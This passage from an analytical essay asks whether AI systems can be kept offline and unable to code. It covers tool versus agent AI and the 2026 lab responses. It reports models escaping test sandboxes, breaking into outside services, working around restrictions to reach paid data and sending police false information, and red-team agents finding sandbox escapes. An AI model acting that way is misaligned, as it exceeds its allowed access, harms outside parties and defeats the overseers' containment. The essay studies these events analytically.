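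On 23 March OpenAI announced *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), tools that connected ChatGPT to other services, at first for a small group of users. It imposed different limits on each kind of access:

- **The browser** could only send GET requests, which fetch a page. It could not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced the risks without eliminating them.
- **The code interpreter** ran the model's Python programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI called this "the right initial tradeoff".
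- **Plugins from other companies**, such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier, could let ChatGPT take actions for a user who asked for them.

Before the launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of the model that reads it. OpenAI used these findings to design its restrictions. The third-party plugins came close to Hilton's bright line because they allowed real-world side effects. However, his line was about training a model for such tasks, and these plugins mostly relied on instructions shown to the model during use. The announcement lists Hilton as a contributor.

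The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, one day before the plugins, and became public about a week later. It asks AI labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols. It does not mention teaching AI to code or connecting it to the internet. The signatories do accuse the labs of falling short of a written standard, the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* of 31 March (2023) add that the pause would not stop anyone from using systems already on the market, so ChatGPT could have kept its browser and code interpreter.

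Tegmark's institute could therefore have named the two rules in its very public letter, but didn't. His list appeared in TIME a month later. The letter was short and aimed at the next generation of models, so the omission doesn't prove that he hadn't yet thought of the rules, but it does make it less likely that everyone in the field already knew them.

At the end of March a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a free program. A user gave it a goal, and it repeatedly called GPT-4 to plan the next step, search the web, and write and run code. Richards needed no special permission, only access to OpenAI's API. The limits on ChatGPT's browser did not apply to outside developers' software, which is a good argument for Tegmark's third rule, against public APIs. OpenAI had noted that many developers were already experimenting with ideas similar to plugins.

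### Why did Claude get web search so late?

Anthropic added web search to its chatbot Claude on 20 March 2025, almost exactly two years after OpenAI announced ChatGPT's browser. At first only paying users in the United States had it, as BusinessGhana reported in *Anthropic adds web search to its Claude chatbot*. By 27 May it was available worldwide on every plan, according to an update to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude can now search the web* (2025).

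Anthropic's delay in adding web search could be read as caution, since its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. The delay put Claude at a disadvantage. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could all search by then, and Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, called the missing feature one of the big remaining reasons to keep using other models.

But Anthropic had already released something riskier in October 2024, a test version of "computer use", which let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Developers could use it to visit websites and to fill in forms, which WebGPT's designers had deliberately prevented. If Anthropic had been keeping Claude offline for safety, it probably wouldn't have released computer use before search. Search more likely came late because of product priorities.

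Anthropic defended computer use with much the same argument as Hilton's, that it was better to deal with the safety problems before models became more dangerous. But it kept Claude off the internet while training it to use a computer, citing safety.

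## Can a useful AI be kept offline and away from code?

A developer can keep an AI offline during training and testing, though this has drawbacks. OpenAI made it a rule for its most advanced models in October 2026. Keeping the finished product offline would be a much bigger sacrifice, because many customers now pay for AI that does things online for them. Keeping an AI from learning to code is harder still, because programming is difficult to separate from its other abilities and the labs depend on AI that can code for their own research.

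### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for an AI that is useful without acting. In May 2012 he published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of Yudkowsky's organization, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong, according to the site's page about him.

Karnofsky objected that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver may follow it or not. He described two kinds of program that begin with the same calculation:

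- **An agent** works out which action would score highest on some measure, and then carries it out.
- **A tool** works out the same thing, and then shows a person the action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well.

Tool AI is AI that computes answers or plans for a person to use and takes no action itself. Karnofsky thought developers could build even an AGI this way. He distinguished this idea from boxing, which people use because an AI may have goals they don't share. In his view, a tool has no goals of its own.

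Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he renamed the idea a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He argued that Google Maps is easy to supervise because everyone knows what a good route is. A plan to cure a disease has far more consequences than anyone could read through, so the tool has to choose which ones to mention. Choosing well requires knowing what people would object to, which is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Asking for the plan that the user will rate highest carries a related danger, since that plan may only look good. OpenAI's Codex researchers later gave the same warning about code.

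This is a strong objection to superhuman tool AI, which was what they were arguing about. It is much weaker when a person can check the AI's work, such as a route, a summary or a short program. But Karnofsky's proposal also depends on people being content with advice when they could have the AI do the job.

### Why tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that AIs would not stay limited to advising people, partly because of market competition. Having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that does this will lose business to one that doesn't. In stock trading, for example, a program that advises a human will lose to programs that trade in a fraction of a second.

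Gwern also denied that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent, a possibility the market argument leaves open. An agent learns to choose actions, and many useful actions are part of learning and thinking, such as choosing which data to study, how long to work on a problem, which database to consult, and which experiment to run next. An AI that makes these choices well will learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it is given.

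Fixing a software bug shows both effects. Suppose a program has started to crash because of a fault introduced in one of its last 1,024 versions. An AI that can't run code has to read the changes and guess. An AI that can run code tries the version in the middle. If that version crashes, the fault entered in the first half, and otherwise it entered in the second. Each run halves the number of candidates, so ten runs find the faulty version. If the AI were instead given results for ten versions picked at random, about 170 candidates would remain on average. Once it has found the faulty version, an AI that can run code can also test a fix, see what breaks and try again.

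A tool could get the same answer by asking a person to do each of the ten runs. But a tool that decides which experiments a person should run is already choosing actions, and the person would do little except slow the process down.

None of this requires the internet. An AI can run programs in a sandbox with no connection, as with the code interpreter that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, and manuals and software libraries can be stored on a disk. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to let an AI run code, but a much weaker reason to connect it to the internet.

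For some years the evidence was mixed. Language models became very capable by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing their training data, which favored the tool side more than Gwern's argument would suggest. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, writing before today's agents, judged that both camps had been "fairly wrong", because AI had turned out more general than Karnofsky's side predicted but "extremely non-agentic".

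Developers then began making it agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons close to Gwern's: training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and users want agents. By 2026 the market had largely proved Gwern right. His claim about intelligence has also held up fairly well, since the labs now follow training on text with reinforcement learning on tasks that involve code and other tools.

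### The incidents of 2026

That training and testing gave agents many chances to access systems they should not have. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident led to Tegmark's call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

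More disclosures followed, and 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, lists several of them:

- Anthropic went back through its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during a test in July and changed its database.
- Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorized actions online in ten rounds of testing.
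- On 20 September an OpenAI model got online during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

程 also counts Google among the companies whose models caused safety incidents from that summer on.

On 9 October, Anthropic described some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in one case Claude sent the Philadelphia police false information about a homicide.

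The older writers on boxing mostly worried that an AI would talk its keeper into releasing it. In these incidents, the weak points seem to have been software flaws and gaps in restrictions, and nobody reported an AI persuading its keeper. This is mildly encouraging because engineers can fix such flaws, but it also means that an AI can get out without being superhumanly persuasive.

### Cutting the connection

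According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused using its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access right after the July incident. OpenAI thus briefly restricted both of the things on Tegmark's list. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", and then reviewed the rest one workload at a time. Research on these models evidently could not go on for long without running code.

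OpenAI wrote that the new security work brought "great cost and delays". It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Other labs can expect similar expenses and delays if they take the same precautions, and can save money and time by skipping them.

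On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would not restore access until it could be confident of controlling its agents, as reported in Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Four days later, more than 400 scientists, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for measures such as "airgapping" for "cyber-capable AI models".

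The letter's request for air gaps covers only AI that is good at attacking computer systems, so it is narrower than Tegmark's internet rule. It also connects his two rules in a new way. An AI that can break into computers nearly always programs well, so the signatories were asking for isolation because of what the AI can do with code. How narrow the request is in practice depends on what counts as "cyber-capable", since many of the strongest general models are now good at hacking.

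OpenAI announced its own rule on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026). During training, its frontier models now search and browse a stored copy of the web instead of the live web. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rule will stay until better safeguards exist. OpenAI also surrounded the stored web with sandboxes, virtual machines, network limits and monitoring, so that one failure should not be enough to let a model out.

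This is still not an air gap. OpenAI said it cannot yet isolate the training systems completely, because it needs some outside services to run and monitor its experiments. To find out how much that matters, it had teams of its strongest models attack the new arrangement, and gave them the source code and documentation. OpenAI reported that the agents found several ways out of the virtual machines. In nearly all of the remaining outside connections, they also found flaws that could give them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed or began monitoring what they found. It said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about.

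OpenAI's models still learn from a copy of the web, as Tegmark's fictional Prometheus did, so the rule limits only what they can reach.

### Does isolation make the tests unrealistic?

The usual objection to strict isolation is that a model has to practice the work it will do. Frontier models need to learn to find information, operate websites and use software, and training without these tasks would prepare them poorly for their later jobs. Isolation could also make safety tests less reliable. Tests in an artificial setting may miss behavior that appears only on real sites, and a model that recognizes a fake website may be more careful there than elsewhere.

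OpenAI's reply is the stored web, which works well for searching and reading. But a model can't place an order or get a reply to an email on a stored page. For such tasks, developers can build working imitations of shops, inboxes and booking sites, though these cost more and lack some of the mess of the real internet. The idea was already around in March 2025, when someone asked *How much do frontier LLMs code and browse while in training* on LessWrong. That person knew that a developer could host websites offline, but not whether the major labs did so or simply connected their models to the internet.

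The reply seems sufficient for training, since a model can make its early mistakes where they harm nobody. It is less convincing for the last tests before release, when developers most need to know how a model behaves on the real internet. A short, closely watched trial on real sites might be worth the risk then. In 2022, Hilton defended connecting models to the internet because mistakes by weak models do little harm, but that argument no longer holds for models that can break into other companies' systems.

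### Products that act online

OpenAI's rule covers research, and the AI its customers use stays connected to the internet. The company launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. On 2 December, less than six weeks after announcing the rule, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported that month. Dots can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects.

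The two policies are compatible. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so it makes sense to keep a model offline until that training is complete and connect it afterwards. Chalmers had recommended something similar. But this argument holds only if the safety training is good enough by release. According to Сизов, Anthropic said in October that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, which online agents depend on. Some of the cases Anthropic disclosed also came from its internal use of Claude, which resembles customers' use more than a laboratory test does.

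Keeping the products offline as well would remove most of this risk, but also most of what the products do. A personal agent that can't reach its user's inbox becomes a tool again. It can draft a reply, but the user has to paste in the message and send the answer. Plenty of people would find that useful, but Meta sells a competing agent, and a company that offered only drafts would be at the disadvantage Gwern described. Partial limits, such as letting an agent read anything but having it ask the user before it sends a message or buys something, remove less of what the products do.

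### Can a lab withhold a skill?

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so current models help build their successors, which the coding rule was supposed to prevent. A lab that followed the rule today would have to give up the AI that writes most of its code, while its competitors kept theirs.

A lab that didn't teach its models to code would also give up some of its ability to keep AI contained. The models that attacked OpenAI's new environment could find its flaws because they understand software very well. Constantin reported that their work led OpenAI to send fixes to several open-source projects and to Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". There would be much less to defend against if no AI could program, but one lab can't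 bring that about by itself.

The Chinese lab Moonshot has tried a narrower version of the coding rule. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported that month. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal can be seen as a success because it doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, or as a failure because it erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. The loss was probably this small because much of hacking is ordinary programming knowledge of how a program works and where it does something its author did not intend, which a model learns from fixing bugs. Moonshot has also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other people can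 train the missing material back in.

A lab can withhold a narrow skill and still release a strong model, but this weakens the skill without removing it. Withholding should work best for abilities that depend on specialized facts found in few places, and worst for abilities that a model can put together from general competence. Hacking seems to depend mostly on general competence.

Building better AI is probably even more so. To apply Moonshot's method to the danger Tegmark had in mind, a lab would remove material about machine learning and keep the rest of programming. The model would still be good at programming and math, and it could learn a lot of the missing field if someone gave it a few textbooks. The lab would also make the model worse at the work its own researchers most want help with, whereas Moonshot gave up something most of its customers don't need.

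A lab could instead leave the skill in place and restrict where the model uses it, for example by denying the model access to the systems that train its successor. Chalmers similarly advised withholding an AI's access to its own code. Such a rule would be easier to check than a rule about what a model knows, because access leaves records. Like the original rule, it would prevent labs from using AI for some of the most valuable work they now give it, in this case training the next model.
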